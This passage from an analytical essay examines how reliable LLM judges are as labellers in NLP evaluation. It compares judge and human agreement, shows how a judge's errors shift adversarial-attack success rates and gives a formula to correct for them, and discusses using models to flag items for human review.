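In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) compared human–judge agreement with human–human agreement, using GPT-4o as the judge. The judge decided whether a chatbot had held its position, partly given way or fully given way after a philosophical challenge, which is a different task from labelling edited texts. On 30 answers that two people had both labelled, the human–human kappa for "held" against "gave way" was 0.395, and the human–judge kappas were 0.405 and 0.469. On a larger set of 152 answers, about 93% of the disagreements between judge and human were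 between neighbouring categories. Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary rather than a faulty judge.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 30 answers, the margin of error on the human kappa is roughly ±0.33. Disagreements between adjacent steps are also common on any three-step scale, because the middle step is next to both of the others.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) provides better evidence. Two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each judged the same 150 examples on whether a reworded question still meant the same as the original and whether a model's answer was faithful to a supplied document.

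| Question | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the judge and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reworded question mean the same? | 0.634 | 0.680 and 0.639 |
| Is the answer faithful to the document? | 0.792 | 0.799 and 0.860 |

The people and the judge were the same in both rows, but agreement was lower on equivalence for all of them, which suggests that equivalence is harder to decide regardless of who labels it.

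Even so, a judge can match the human agreement rate and still be wrong about clear texts. Suppose a set contains 50 clear texts, on which all readers agree, and 50 disputed ones, on which readers split 70% to 30% between two labels. The table shows the number of texts on which a randomly chosen reader would agree with a second reader, and with a judge that always picks the majority label on disputed texts.

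| Compared with one reader | Agreement on 50 clear texts | Agreement on 50 disputed texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| Judge | 44 | 35 | 79 |

The judge mislabels six clear texts, but its agreement with the majority on disputed texts offsets these errors, so they are not visible in the totals.

To tell whether a judge disagrees with human readers because it made a mistake or because the text is unclear, a researcher needs several readers per text and a separate result for the clear texts. If the judge contradicts a nearly unanimous panel, the judge is probably wrong. If the panel splits 5–5, either label is defensible, and it is more useful to test whether the judge can identify the text as unclear. The readers who sort the texts into clear and unclear should be different from those who provide the labels used to score the judge. Otherwise, a disputed text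 can be classed as clear because its readers happened to agree.

The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this design. Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. If their agreement on a type of edit was below 0.75, the researchers declared that type unmeasurable and didn't count it against the judges.

One type of edit that failed added a descriptive phrase to something the sentence already mentioned. In a batch of 46 new edits, one of the three human labellers thought the claim had changed in 32, while the other two almost never did. That labeller agreed with the others at a rate of 0.877 on the main batch, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. The labellers apparently disagreed about whether a more precise description makes a stronger claim. The instructions didn't settle this, so there was no right answer for a judge to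 match.

With deleted hedges, by contrast, people agreed at a rate of 0.851, but the judges changed their verdict on only 21.0%. The test included 246 edits in total that changed the claim, and all three people apparently agreed on 217 of them. Even if the judges missed all of the other 29, they must still have missed more than 60% of the 217 on average, so disagreement among the people cannot explain most of the judges' failures.

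### What a judge does to a success rate

When an attack counts only if an LLM judge approves the edit, the reported success rate depends partly on the judge. Sharma and colleagues reworded questions to make a model stop answering faithfully from a document, and counted a success only if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite considered the new question equivalent to the original. With their chosen settings, one attack succeeded against Gemma 3 1B on 80% of questions before the judge's check and 20% after it. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 83% and 17%. Judging by the fractions, each figure rests on only about 15 questions, but the judge removed at least three quarters of the apparent successes in both cases.

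The judge also accepts some doubtful rewordings. In one of the paper's examples, which presumably passed the check, the original question asks for the best description of a tumour disease that affects Tasmanian devils, while the reworded question asks for the biological classification of an organism that causes such tumours. A reader could reasonably call those different questions. If the published precision figures treat "equivalent" as the positive answer, the two human checkers rejected 18.5% and 10.7% of the rewordings that the judge accepted.

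Even an accurate judge can distort the attack success rate when valid edits are rare. Suppose an attack changes a model's answer on 100 texts, only 10 of which have kept their label, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of both the valid and the invalid edits. It will accept 9 of the 10 valid edits and 9 of the 90 invalid ones. The evaluator then reports 18 successes, half of them invalid.

A human-labelled sample makes it possible to correct this. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of valid edits and a share $b$ of invalid ones, and accepts a share $r$ of all the edits, the share that is really valid is

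$$v = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.18 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.10$, the correct figure. The sample has to come from the attack's successes, because a judge may do well on ordinary paraphrases and much worse on texts found by a program searching for wording the judge would accept. The formula also assumes that each edit is either valid or invalid, so unclear texts still leave a range of possible values.

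### Where language models help

The strongest reason to use an LLM judge is to avoid the cost of having people label a new set of texts for every new attack. A model can also label texts quickly enough to reject bad edits during the attack. However, Sharma and colleagues found that running the judge on every candidate required too much computation for attacks that try thousands of them, so they used a similarity score during the search and the judge only at the end.

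Language models can also be more consistent than people. Four of the seven judges in the table above had a regrade agreement of 0.96 or more, whereas the crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues often changed their own answers, though on different tasks and deliberately difficult texts. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, because it also repeats its mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most changes but had the lowest regrade agreement.

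Some labels are easy enough for a language model to assign with little supervision. In 2023, GPT-4 already gave the same label as a person on 96–99% of the news articles that could be labelled, probably because changing a few words seldom alters an article's topic.

For harder labels, a language model can select which texts people should read. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human readers instead of deleting them. In their French data, Gemini's ratings flagged 426 of the 1,693 pairs, including 85 of the 112 that native speakers didn't support. People could therefore have found 76% of the problem pairs by reading a quarter of the benchmark. Deleting all 426 would have removed 341 good pairs.

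A judge used this way should flag too many pairs rather than too few. Gemini agreed with readers on only 77.9% of the French pairs, compared with 91.7% for the LLM panel, but it found nearly twice as many of the unsupported ones. Of the English pairs, the LLM panel would have flagged six for people to read and left 17 of the 19 unsupported ones in the benchmark.

People also need to read a random sample of what the judge accepts, because reading only the flagged items won't reveal what it missed. In the French benchmark, 27 of the 1,267 pairs accepted using Gemini's ratings, or about 2%, were unsupported. A sample of 300 would contain about six of them, enough for a rough estimate of how many bad labels are left.
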